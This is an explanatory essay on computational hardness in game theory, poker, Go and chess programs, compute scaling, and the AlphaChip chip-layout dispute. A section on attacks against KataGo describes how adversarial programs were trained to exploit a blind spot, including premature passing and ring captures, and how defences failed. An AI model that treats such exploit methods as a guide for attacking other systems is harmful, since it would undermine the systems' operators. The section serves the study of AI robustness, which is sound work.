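Rubinstein proved that the sampling algorithm is close to the best possible for some fixed ε, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. Under this hypothesis, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium in a two-player game takes at least *n*^((log *n*)^(1 − o(1))) steps. The o(1) term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so this lower bound nearly matches Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's running time.

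The match comes from the size of the game that Rubinstein constructs. If the two programs in an END-OF-A-LINE instance have size *s*, each player in the game has roughly 2^(√*s*) options. With *s* = 100, that is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If finding the end of the line takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so does finding the equilibrium. That equals 1,024¹⁰ steps, where the exponent 10 is the base-2 logarithm of 1,024.

His theorem proves that such an ε exists, but it could be far below 0.3. Nobody knows whether a polynomial method could guarantee 0.1 or 0.01 in every two-player game. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that, under the same assumption, no polynomial method can guarantee any fixed ε below 1, even 0.99, once the number of players is large enough. They construct a game in which the average payoff is always low, yet every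 player could earn almost 1 by switching strategy unless the players' behaviour reveals an approximate equilibrium of a smaller, hard game.

Deng and colleagues also describe an earlier result with an exact threshold, for networks in which each player has two options and interacts with only a few neighbours. If everyone tosses a coin, each player earns the average of the two options, so switching can gain them at most 0.5. Guaranteeing any fixed ε below 0.5 is as hard as END-OF-A-LINE. Coin tossing also gives the best possible guarantee for MAX-3SAT, though that result assumes P ≠ NP.

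### Whether the new 3-SAT algorithm matters

Despite its similar name, Rubinstein's assumption is a different conjecture from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which AI-produced proofs refuted in October 2026. He states it as "Solving ENDOFALINE requires time 2^Ω̃(*n*)", where *n* is now the size of the two programs. The Ω means "at least some constant times". The tilde means the bound ignores any fixed power of log *n*, so the exponent could be *n* / (log *n*)⁵, for example. Rubinstein mentions ETH only as the NP counterpart of his hypothesis. As evidence for his hypothesis, he cites proofs that any method that runs the two programs without examining their code needs exponential time.

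The new algorithm can also find ends of lines, because the statement that a point is the end of a line translates into a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is at most proportional to the size of the programs. It would therefore contradict a stricter hypothesis that required 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* > 0. An algorithm with an exponent of *n*^0.99 would contradict Rubinstein's hypothesis too, but the new one lowers the exponent by less than a factor of √log *n*, which the tilde already allows. Deng and colleagues likewise conclude that the refutations of ETH do not directly contradict Rubinstein's hypothesis.

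A related result did depend on ETH itself. A player or regulator may want a particular kind of equilibrium, such as one with nearly the highest total payoff any equilibrium can offer. In 2015 Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein showed that a polynomial-time method for finding such an approximate equilibrium would make it possible to solve 3-SAT in about 2^(√*n*) steps, ignoring powers of log *n* in the exponent. If ETH is true, 3-SAT can't be solved that fast, so no such method exists.

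Their translation is still valid now that ETH has been disproved. The new algorithm's exponent is only slightly smaller than *n* and far above √*n*, so a fast method for the best equilibrium would still be a much greater breakthrough than the one of October 2026. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the weaker conjecture that the new algorithms leave intact, the lower bound for a game with *N* options shrinks only slightly, from about *N*^(log *N*) to about *N*^((log *N*)^0.98).

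AI systems may also have strengthened the case for hardness. According to Deng and colleagues, an OpenAI preprint reports a proof of the "PCP-for-PPAD" conjecture. If the proof is correct, then in some large games, finding strategies that nearly satisfy even most of the players is as hard as solving END-OF-A-LINE.

### What the market can't find either

Kamal Jain, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, concluded from these results that "if your laptop can't find it, neither can the market." Economists often predict behaviour by assuming that people will settle into an equilibrium. But if no computer can find one, traders have no obvious way of reaching it. Papadimitriou made the same argument to Communications of the ACM and said that the Nash equilibrium has serious credibility problems as the central concept of game theory.

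Traders adjust to one another rather than calculating an equilibrium. *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (2026) examines three families of adjustment rules that always lead to an equilibrium. In each family, the calculations take exponential time in the worst case unless complexity classes that most specialists consider different are equal.

Even players with unlimited computing power would face another obstacle, because each starts out knowing only their own payoffs. Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that in some games, players must tell each other an enormous amount about those payoffs to find even an approximate equilibrium. Their proof doesn't rely on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. Rubinstein's 2016 paper contains a similar result for games with many players, where any method must look up exponentially many payoffs.

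Jain's remark is too sweeping to apply to every market, because the theorems concern the hardest games and a particular market may be an easy one. People can also reach weaker kinds of stability. At a traffic light, for example, one driver gets a green light and the other a red, and neither gains by disobeying. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. A linear program can find one when all the payoffs are known, and Roughgarden suggests that it may often be a better prediction than a Nash equilibrium. So the results are a good reason to distrust some economic models.

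These hardness results are a much poorer reason to expect a weaker player to be safe from a stronger one. The hardness applies to both players, and neither needs to find an equilibrium to do well. Rubinstein told Communications of the ACM that selfish players try to maximise their payoff rather than find an equilibrium.

A smaller ε does not necessarily give the players a better result, whereas a shorter route is always better for a delivery company. The simple method for the tram produced a 0.2-approximate equilibrium, in which the passenger earned 0.8 and the inspector 0.5. In the exact equilibrium, the passenger earns only 0.6 and the inspector still earns 0.5.

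A strong player needs a good reply to what the opponent actually does. This is easy to compute because, as Li and Li note, comparing the payoffs of the available options is enough. With 1,000 options on each side, this takes about a million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a millisecond. If the inspector learns that the passenger pays 70% of the time, staying away earns the inspector 0.7, compared with 0.5 in equilibrium. Learning the 70% is harder, and takes observation more than calculation. In a general game, one player's gain isn't necessarily the other's loss, and here the passenger also does better, earning 0.72 instead of 0.6.

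A defender of the sceptical view could reply that a strong player who isn't in equilibrium can be exploited in turn. Once the inspector always stays away, a passenger who notices can dodge the fare every time, earning 1 while the inspector earns nothing. Finding a good reply takes little computing power, so weak players can do it too, and a large computer doesn't protect a player who behaves predictably.

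This is a danger, but a strong player can limit it without finding an equilibrium. If the player assumes the opponent only wants to minimize the player's payoff, the problem becomes a zero-sum game, and a linear program can find the highest payoff the player can guarantee. The inspector can guarantee 0.5 by always checking, and the passenger can guarantee 0.6 by always paying. These guarantees equal the equilibrium payoffs in this game, but in other games an equilibrium can give a higher payoff. A careful player could start with the strategy that has the best guarantee and depart from it only with good evidence about what the opponent will do.

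With three or more players, finding an equilibrium is hard even in zero-sum games. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who makes no choices and whose payoff cancels out the other two players' combined payoff. Finding an equilibrium of the larger game is then at least as hard as finding one of the original. Yet poker programs have beaten professionals at six-player tables without any proof that their strategies were close to an equilibrium.

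## Poker, chess and Go: winning without solving the game

Competitive games are a useful test of the sceptical argument because theorists have proved some of their strongest hardness results about these games, yet programs still beat the best human players.

### What the theorems about chess and Go cover

Ordinary chess has only one board size, so to study how its difficulty grows, theorists use a generalised game on an *n*-by-*n* board, with more pieces on larger boards. They ask whether the player to move can force a win from a given position. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that answering this question takes exponential time in the worst case. In 1983 John Michael Robson proved the same for Go under the Japanese rule on repeated captures. These results don't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture, because the proofs translate problems already known to need exponential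 time into positions on large enough boards.

The ordinary board has a finite number of positions, so a program could play perfectly without any calculation by looking up the best move in a table. That table would need roughly 10⁴⁴ entries for chess and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go, which is far too many to build, so perfect play is out of reach for now. The theorems don't explain this, because they would still be true if 8-by-8 chess were trivial. Generalised checkers also takes exponential time, yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta proved that the ordinary game is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

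The best programs play far better than people. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that by 2018 a human working with a Go program played no better than the program alone.

### How a program learns to bluff

Poker is harder to analyse than chess in one respect, because players can't see each other's cards. If someone bets only with strong cards, each bet reveals a strong hand and the opponent folds. A good strategy therefore has to bluff at the right rate.

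Since 2007 most strong poker programs have found that rate with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which a program plays against itself and records how much better each alternative would have done. For example, in a tiny game, Alice and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Bob holds a king. Alice receives an ace or a queen with equal probability, and only she sees it. She can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet another chip. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his chip, or call by adding another chip and comparing cards. Alice should always bet with the ace, so she only has to decide how often to bluff with the queen.

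1. Start with even odds. Alice bluffs half the time and Bob calls half the time.
2. Work out what each option earns against the opponent's present strategy. A bluff loses two chips if Bob calls and wins one if he folds, so on average it loses 0.5. Checking with the queen always loses 1.
3. Compare each option with what Alice's mixture earned, which was −0.75. Bluffing would have earned 0.25 more and checking 0.25 less. These differences are the regrets.
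4. Add up the regrets over all rounds so far, and choose each option in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. Only bluffing has a positive total, so Alice bluffs every time in round two. The same calculation leads Bob to call every time.
5. Repeat. In round two Alice's bluffs lose 2, while checking would have lost 1. The total for checking rises from −0.25 to 0.75 and the total for bluffing stays at 0.25, so she bluffs a quarter of the time in round three.
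6. Average the strategies from all rounds. Individual rounds swing back and forth, but in a two-player zero-sum game the averages approach an equilibrium.

In the equilibrium of this game, Alice bluffs with a third of her queens and Bob calls two-thirds of her bets. Alice then wins an average of a third of a chip per hand. Her average profit would fall to zero if she never bluffed, because Bob could fold whenever she bet, or if she always bluffed, because he could always call.

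In a real poker game, the program keeps a separate set of regrets for every situation where a player must decide. It weights these regrets by how likely the cards and the other players' choices are to lead to that situation.

### Solving one kind of poker

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, all players share five cards on the table, and there are four rounds of betting. The smallest version that people play competitively is heads-up limit hold'em, in which two players bet fixed amounts. It has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. In the late 1990s the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve a game as large as full-scale poker.

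Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had essentially solved the game. They used a faster form of CFR that resets negative totals to zero, so an option that did badly early on can return as soon as it becomes useful. The calculation took 68.5 days on about 4,800 processor cores, equivalent to 900 years on a single core.

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. A strategy's exploitability is the most it can expect to lose to an opponent who knows it completely, and it plays the same role here as the optimality gap does for delivery routes. The finished strategy's exploitability is just under 1 mbb. Even someone who played the best counter-strategy against the program for 12 hours a day over 70 years could not expect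 to show, with 95% confidence, that its play was imperfect.

A program can do well against ordinary opponents and still be highly exploitable. When the same group tested older programs against the new strategy, many lost very little per hand, although an opponent with full knowledge of their strategies could have won far more from them.

### Libratus and Pluribus

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet almost any amount, which raises the number of decision points in the two-player game to about 10¹⁶¹, more than any computer could visit. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how their program Libratus coped. It first used CFR on a simplified game that treats similar hands and similar bets as identical, which gave it a rough overall strategy. From the third betting round onwards, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the situation it was in. Overnight,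 it calculated replies to bet sizes that its opponents had often used that day.

In January 2017 Libratus beat four leading specialists by 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand over 120,000 hands. If the hands are independent, luck alone would produce a result this good about 0.02% of the time. The calculation during play was essential. Without it, the rough strategy roughly matched the best earlier program, losing by 8 mbb with a margin of error of 15. With it, Libratus beat the same program by 63 mbb.

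Their next program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em. With that many players, CFR isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and finding one by any method is hard in the worst case, as the previous section explained. Even playing an equilibrium might not help. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* illustrates this with a game in which several lemonade sellers each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each seller calculates a different one and takes a place in it, the sellers will probably end up unevenly spaced. This can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

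Brown and Sandholm therefore set out only to beat strong players. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won 48 mbb per hand. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* gives this as about $480 per 100 hands, and quotes Brown as saying that elite professionals hope to win about that much from weaker players. The standard error was 25 mbb, so the evidence is weaker than for Libratus. Pluribus also won a second experiment, in which two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. It won 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15.

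| Program | Game | Result per hand | Hands against professionals | Processor time to compute the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (Bowling's group) | Two players, limit | Loses at most about 1 mbb to any opponent | None needed for the bound | 7.9 million core hours |
| Libratus | Two players, no limit | Won 147 mbb | 120,000 | About 15 million core hours |
| Pluribus | Six players, no limit | Won 48 mbb | 10,000 | 12,400 core hours |

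The figure for Libratus comes from Fortune (2019). Pluribus used less than a thousandth as much processor time as Libratus, although its game had four more players. Its designers estimated that renting the machines would have cost $144. During play, Pluribus used two processors, while Libratus used 100.

A better search method explains much of this saving. Libratus had always calculated to the end of the hand, which takes far more computation when there are more players. Pluribus looked only a limited number of moves ahead and allowed each player four ways of continuing from there, such as folding more often or raising more often. This kept it from settling on a strategy that worked only if its opponents never changed theirs.

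In Stratego, a board game in which each player's pieces are hidden from the other, a new method also later succeeded where larger budgets had not. Programs that cost millions of dollars to train had failed to match the best human players. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025), by Samuel Sokota and colleagues, reports a program that cost a few thousand dollars to train and is far stronger than top human players.

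### How much strength more compute buys

These comparisons mix the effects of better methods and different amounts of compute. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers have trained many versions of the same program with different amounts of it. They mostly used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind method that learns a game by playing against itself. For each board position, a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then tries out sequences of those moves and finds better moves than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network to match the search results, which makes the next search better.

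Researchers compare the resulting players by Elo rating, the system used earlier to compare Komodo and Carlsen. Its formula gives a player with a 100-point lead an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 0.64. In a game without draws, this means the stronger player wins 64% of games. If the games are independent, that player's chance of winning a match is 75% over five games, 93% over 25 games and 99.8% over 101 games.

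In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much computing power such a lead takes in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. Each pair of versions for the same board size then played 1,024 games. In the range between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the best achievable rating by about 500 points.

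Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did the same for Connect Four and for Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces, rotating a quarter of the board after every move. They rated more than 2,000 trained players. Strength grew at nearly the same rate in both games, but more slowly than in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but suggest that the type of game or the design of the network may be responsible.

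| Study | Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Elo points per doubling | Expected score against a player with half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | About 500 | About 150 | 70% |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four, Pentago | About 220 | About 66 | 59% |

Jones finds that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. He points out that a very simple contest gives the same odds. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws has a two-thirds chance of winning.

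At the Hex rate, a player with 58% more compute than its opponent has a 100-point lead and is nearly certain to win a 101-game match. At the rate for Connect Four and Pentago, the same lead takes about 2.8 times the opponent's compute. The sceptics are right that each further 100 points requires a larger increase in compute than the last, since compute has to grow by the same factor each time. But a player's advantage in a contest depends on the ratio between the two sides' compute. A player with ten times the opponent's compute has the same advantage at any scale, until one of them approaches perfect play. If the opponent also increases its compute tenfold, the advantage disappears.

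Extra computing power stops helping once a program plays perfectly. In Connect Four, the largest networks came within 10 rating points of a program that never makes a mistake, and further growth gained nothing. In Hex, each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. A single graphics card reached perfect play on a 9-by-9 board in under three hours, but if the trend continued, it would need about 97,000 years on a 19-by-19 board. Yet each tenfold increase in compute raised the rating by about the same amount on every board Jones tested, so extra compute was just as useful against an opponent on larger boards.

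Compute can also go into search during play. Jones found that a program trained with ten times more compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. Extra training, done once, can therefore reduce the compute needed for every later game.

These regularities don't hold for every game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) extended the work to checkers and the African game Oware, where increasing a network's size stopped helping beyond a certain point and could make it play worse. Endgame positions are unusually common in those games, and the larger networks seem to have learned them at the expense of more important early positions. All these experiments used small games and small networks, so I would not rely on the exact rates for chess or Go.

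### The attacks on KataGo

Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found an exception (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Their attacking programs won most games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, but lost to human amateurs, even though KataGo plays far above the level of any human.

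The attackers trained much as AlphaZero does, but always against KataGo, which did not learn from the games. Each attacker started with a random network and played early, weak versions of KataGo before moving on to stronger ones. It could query a copy of KataGo's network for its response to any position, but could not see the network's internal numbers.

The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. Training the attacker took about 0.13% of the compute used for KataGo. Once KataGo followed a simple rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

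A second attacker, trained against KataGo with this rule in place, found a deeper weakness. It let KataGo form a large ring around some stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before it. Training the attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The table gives the attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

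| Positions KataGo examined before each move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Searching about 2,400 times more positions helped, but KataGo still lost nearly three games in four.

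One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to do the same without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such an attack under way. The old attacker then lost all 50 games against a new version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the new versions, using roughly half as much computation as its original training. It then won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when it examined 100,000. The defence meant that attacks required more computation and succeeded less often, but it did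 not remove the weakness.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three stronger defences, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

KataGo thus plays extremely well on average but very badly in the worst case. Training against itself made it strong in the positions that arise in self-play, where large rings are rare. A rating calculated from ordinary games can't reveal this weakness. Two-player limit hold'em is different because researchers could directly calculate how exploitable the final strategy was, which is impossible for a game as large as Go.

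The attacks also show that the side with more compute can lose. A program trained with a seventh of KataGo's compute beat it, and so did a person with none. But both had advantages that a weaker side often lacks. The program could practise against a copy of KataGo, the person could study that program's games, and KataGo made the same mistake every time. A stronger player that adapted after losing would be harder to beat this way.

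### From the board to business and war

Brown and Sandholm expect methods like theirs to be useful in business strategy, negotiation, cybersecurity and military planning, where information is also hidden. They have a commercial interest in this, since both partly own two companies that license the technology. The idea is plausible because their programs don't depend on poker expertise, but the programs do depend on several features of games.

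All these programs learned by playing enormous numbers of practice games, which is possible because the rules determine exactly what each move does. A price war or an invasion has no such rules, so somebody would have to build a simulator and guess how customers, soldiers or voters react. With more compute, a program would find better strategies for the simulator, including some that work there only because the guesses are wrong.

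The guarantees for two-player zero-sum games also disappear when rivals can cooperate. Poker's rules forbid collusion, and the copies of Pluribus couldn't collude on purpose. Pluribus beat five opponents who played separately, which is weak evidence of how it would do against five who shared their cards. States and firms often form alliances, many of them against whoever is strongest, so a decisive advantage would require beating all of one's rivals together.

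Games also give both sides equal starting positions and a fresh start after each defeat. A firm with a better strategy may face a competitor with ten times its capital, and a country that loses one war may not be able to fight another. A side that wins 64% of the time has a 36% chance of losing a conflict that happens only once. The better side benefits more from repetition in the many small decisions within a conflict or a business, such as where to send supplies or what price to quote.

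Financial trading is probably the closest real-world match to these games. It has fairly fixed rules, one trader's gain is often another's loss, and a firm can make thousands of similar trades a day, so a small edge can add up. But rivals can study a predictable program's trades and look for a blind spot, as the Go player did with KataGo.

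## Chip layout: a disputed test of learning against established methods

In 2020, researchers at Google used the kind of self-taught program that had mastered Go to arrange the parts of the company's computer chips. They reported better layouts than human experts produce. Other chip designers disputed this, and the argument has lasted for years. The case is useful because the competing methods use very different amounts of compute for the same task. The chips also run AI, so a large gain would let AI systems improve the hardware they depend on.

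### What a placer has to arrange

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. A block contains macros, which are large rectangular parts such as memories, and standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. The four-core version of BlackParrot, an openly available processor design, has 220 macros and more than 680,000 standard cells. A netlist records which parts the wires must connect. A placer, which may be a person or a program, positions every part so that none overlap.

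The main aim is to keep wires short, because long ones use more power and delay signals. The placer also has to avoid congestion, where more wires need to cross a region than can fit, so some have to detour. A signal is late if it arrives after the next tick of the chip's clock, and engineers judge a layout's timing by adding up how late its signals are.

A wire's exact route isn't known until a later stage of the design, so placers estimate its length. As Igor Markov (2024) explains in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, they draw the smallest rectangle around the points the wire has to connect, then add its width and height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Most placement research tries to minimise the total of these estimates over all wires.

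In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) calculate that there are more than 10^2,500 ways to place 1,000 groups of parts on a grid of 1,000 squares, and compare this with 10^360 for Go. The number of possible layouts is a poor measure of difficulty. Researchers found the best walking tour of Korean bars even though that problem had far more possible solutions.

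### What the theory rules out

Placement is NP-hard. The most similar problem in complexity theory is the quadratic assignment problem, which has *n* parts, *n* slots, a number of wires between each pair of parts and a distance between each pair of slots. The task is to give every part its own slot in a way that minimizes the total wire length. If the wires form a single ring through all the parts, this is the travelling salesman problem.

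In 1976 Sartaj Sahni and Teofilo Gonzalez proved that no fast method for this problem can guarantee a solution within any fixed ratio of the optimum unless P = NP. Ordinary distances make such a guarantee possible for delivery routes, but not here. Maurice Queyranne showed in 1986 that the problem is just as hard to approximate when all the slots lie on a straight line.

His proof uses huge gaps between groups of slots, much as the proof for delivery routes used missing roads. The circuit's parts form separate clusters, and wires connect only parts in the same cluster. Every wire can be short only if the clusters fit exactly into the groups, and deciding whether they fit is an NP-complete packing problem.

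This proof doesn't carry over to chips, because a chip has no such gaps. A cluster that spills over into neighbouring slots needs only slightly longer wires. In 1989 Mark Hansen described a fast method for placing parts of equal size on an even grid. For *n* parts, its result is at most (log *n*)² times the optimum, up to a constant factor. For a million parts, (log *n*)² is about 190, so the guarantee is too loose to help an engineer.

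The difficulty of packing carries over to chip layout. On a nearly full chip, even deciding whether macros of different sizes fit is NP-complete. Engineers avoid this problem by leaving some of the space empty. In the main public tests of Google's method, the parts filled 68% of the block.

### Three ways to place a circuit

Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, improves a layout through small random changes:

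1. Start with any layout, for example with the macros in a spiral around the edge.
2. Make a random change, such as swapping two macros.
3. If the change lowers the cost, keep it. If it raises the cost by Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is called the temperature.
4. Lower *T* slightly and repeat.

Accepting some bad changes early lets the program escape from layouts that no single swap can improve. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues start with *T* = 0.005 and costs of around 1 in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (first posted in 2023, rewritten in 2025). A change that raises the cost by 0.005 has a 37% chance of being accepted at first, and practically none by the end, when *T* is 0.00000001. They run 80 copies of the program at once, and nine times they replace all 80 with copies of the best eight.

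Analytical placers move all the parts at once. They replace the wire-length estimate with a smooth function, so they can use calculus to find which way to move each part. Minimizing wire length alone would pull all the parts into one heap, so the placer adds a penalty for crowding. RePlAce, a program from the University of California, San Diego, treats the parts as electric charges that repel one another. As the penalty grows, the parts spread out, and a final step shifts them into exact positions without overlaps. According to Markov, methods of this type have been the best on all large public test circuits since the 2000s.

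Google's method, later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards:

1. Lay a grid over the block and combine the standard cells into several hundred clusters.
2. Feed the netlist and the positions of the macros placed so far into a neural network, which gives each free square a probability. Draw a square for the next macro.
3. After the last macro, position the clusters with a simpler method that treats wires as springs.
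4. Calculate a cost from the estimated wire length, congestion and crowding. The lower the cost, the higher the reward.
5. Adjust the network so that choices which led to a low cost become more likely, then start again.

The program gets no reward until it places the last macro, so it needs a great many attempts to learn which of its choices were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) names this as a weakness of AlphaChip. But the network can train on other blocks first, which its designers call pre-training, while annealing starts from scratch each time.

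### Circuits with a known best layout

For delivery routes, programs such as Concorde can prove how close a tour is to the best one. Nobody has comparably tight lower bounds for the layouts of large chips. In *Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms* (2003), Chin-Chih Chang, Jason Cong and Min Xie avoided this problem by building circuits with known optimal layouts. They arranged the cells on a grid, then added wires only between close neighbours, so that each wire was as short as possible for the number of cells it joined. The total wire length was therefore also the shortest possible. They then deleted the positions and gave the circuits, called PEKO, to four leading placement programs.

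The wires in the resulting layouts were on average 1.46 to 2.38 times as long as in the optimum, depending on the placer, and up to 2.53 times as long in the worst case. Each tenfold increase in the number of cells made the average result 4 to 25% worse. Delivery routes of the time were within a fraction of a percent of the optimum, so chip layout seemed to have far more room for improvement.

Analytical placers removed most of this gap within a few years. But PEKO circuits are unusual because all their wires are local, while a real chip needs some long wires in any layout. A placer that does badly on PEKO may do better on a real chip, or the reverse.

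Cheng and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't require knowing the optimum. They joined four copies of a processor called Ariane into one large circuit. Repeating a good layout of one copy four times gives a layout of the whole circuit, so a placer shouldn't need much more than four times the wire it uses for one copy. Annealing used 6.4% more than that, AlphaChip 3.7% more and human designers 2.8% more. RePlAce used 2.2% less, which suggests that its layout of the single copy had room for improvement. This check measures only how much worse a placer gets as circuits grow, so a placer that is equally poor at every size would pass.

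### Google's claim and the first replication

Mirhoseini and colleagues reported in *Nature* in June 2021 that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on all important measures. They wrote that human designers work for months with commercial software and wait up to 72 hours to evaluate each layout.

The improvements were uneven. On the five blocks from Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs, its AI chips) that the paper reports, AlphaChip's layouts used 2.8% less wire in total than the human designers' layouts. The latest signal was less late than in the human designs on every block, but total lateness was greater on three. AlphaChip's layouts used less power on three blocks and slightly more on two. RePlAce used less wire overall than AlphaChip, but its latest signal was later on every block.

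Some researchers inside Google wrote a paper claiming that well-implemented annealing beat AlphaChip, and Google declined to let them publish it. In early 2022 Google released code for its method, but not the TPU blocks. Cheng and colleagues filled in missing pieces of the code and tested it on public designs. In 2023 they reported that annealing and a commercial placer from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, both did better than Google's method. Andrew Kahng, the senior member of that group, retracted the article he had written to introduce the original paper to *Nature*'s readers.

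Markov, who works for Synopsys, another maker of chip-design software, reviewed the evidence in 2024 and added his own objections. The six hours exclude pre-training, for which Mirhoseini and colleagues used 20 graphics processors for 48 hours. Those 960 processor-hours are ten times as many as the longest run on a single block. Five blocks are also a small sample for a measure as noisy as timing. AlphaChip places macros one at a time, which is among the simplest known approaches, and it can't move a macro once it has placed it. Markov also alleged misconduct, based partly on claims by a researcher who sued Google after being dismissed.

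### Google's reply

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, rejected the allegations of misconduct. According to a court filing they cited, the dismissed researcher had told a Google investigator that he had no evidence of fraud. They also pointed out that Markov had not disclosed his employer or his part in writing the unpublished Google paper. They added that an internal committee had found that the paper's experiments did not support its claims.

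Goldie and colleagues mainly objected that Cheng and colleagues had not tested the real method. The 2023 study left out pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compared to judging AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game. On the Ariane processor, a network without pre-training had needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. Cheng and colleagues also used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16. Goldie and colleagues argued that the replication's training was stopped too early and that it used designs for older manufacturing processes, where different problems limit the layout.

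Goldie and colleagues also described a blind test from May 2020. Engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. The software licences forbid public comparisons, so outsiders can't check these results.

In September 2023, *Nature* warned readers that the performance claims were in question and began a second review. A year later, it removed the warning and published an addendum by the original team. At the same time, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the name AlphaChip and a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. But Markov told *Communications of the ACM* that the new release was still slower than annealing and no better.

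Google says it used ten AlphaChip layouts in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in a third, called Trillium. Companies don't usually put bad layouts into expensive chips, so this is good evidence that the method is usable. It is weaker evidence that the method beats the alternatives, because Google hasn't published results from a current commercial placer on the same blocks.

### The retest of 2025

The rewritten study by Cheng and colleagues, which a journal accepted after peer review in December 2025, answers most of Google's objections. They started with Google's own pre-trained network, ran up to 256 programs to collect training data, trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggest, and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. They kept to eight graphics processors, as Google engineers had recommended. On the one design Google had released, their AlphaChip runs scored better than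 Google's published result, so they were probably using the method correctly.

The table gives the results for the three open designs in the 7-nanometre process. To calculate compute, I followed their rule of counting each graphics processor as ten ordinary processors.

| Design | Method | Processor-hours | Wire (metres) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane (133 macros) | AlphaChip | 12,200 | 1.01 | 105 |
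| | Annealing | 870 | 0.89 | 141 |
| | Commercial placer | 0.3 | 0.84 | 146 |
| | Human | Under 12 hours' work | 1.18 | 82 |
| BlackParrot (220 macros) | AlphaChip | 19,600 | 8.88 | 1,449 |
| | Annealing | 780 | 7.27 | 425 |
| | Commercial placer | 5 | 6.10 | 240 |
| | Human | Under 12 hours' work | 6.52 | 357 |
| MemPool Group (324 macros) | AlphaChip | 37,900 | 27.21 | 629 |
| | Annealing | 820 | 26.90 | 941 |
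| | Commercial placer | 9 | 23.26 | 225 |
| | Human | Under 12 hours' work | 24.57 | 193 |

The commercial placer used less wire than AlphaChip on every design, with a tiny fraction of the compute. AlphaChip did better against annealing than this table suggests. Over nine tests, which also covered two older processes, it had less total lateness than annealing in six but used more wire in seven.

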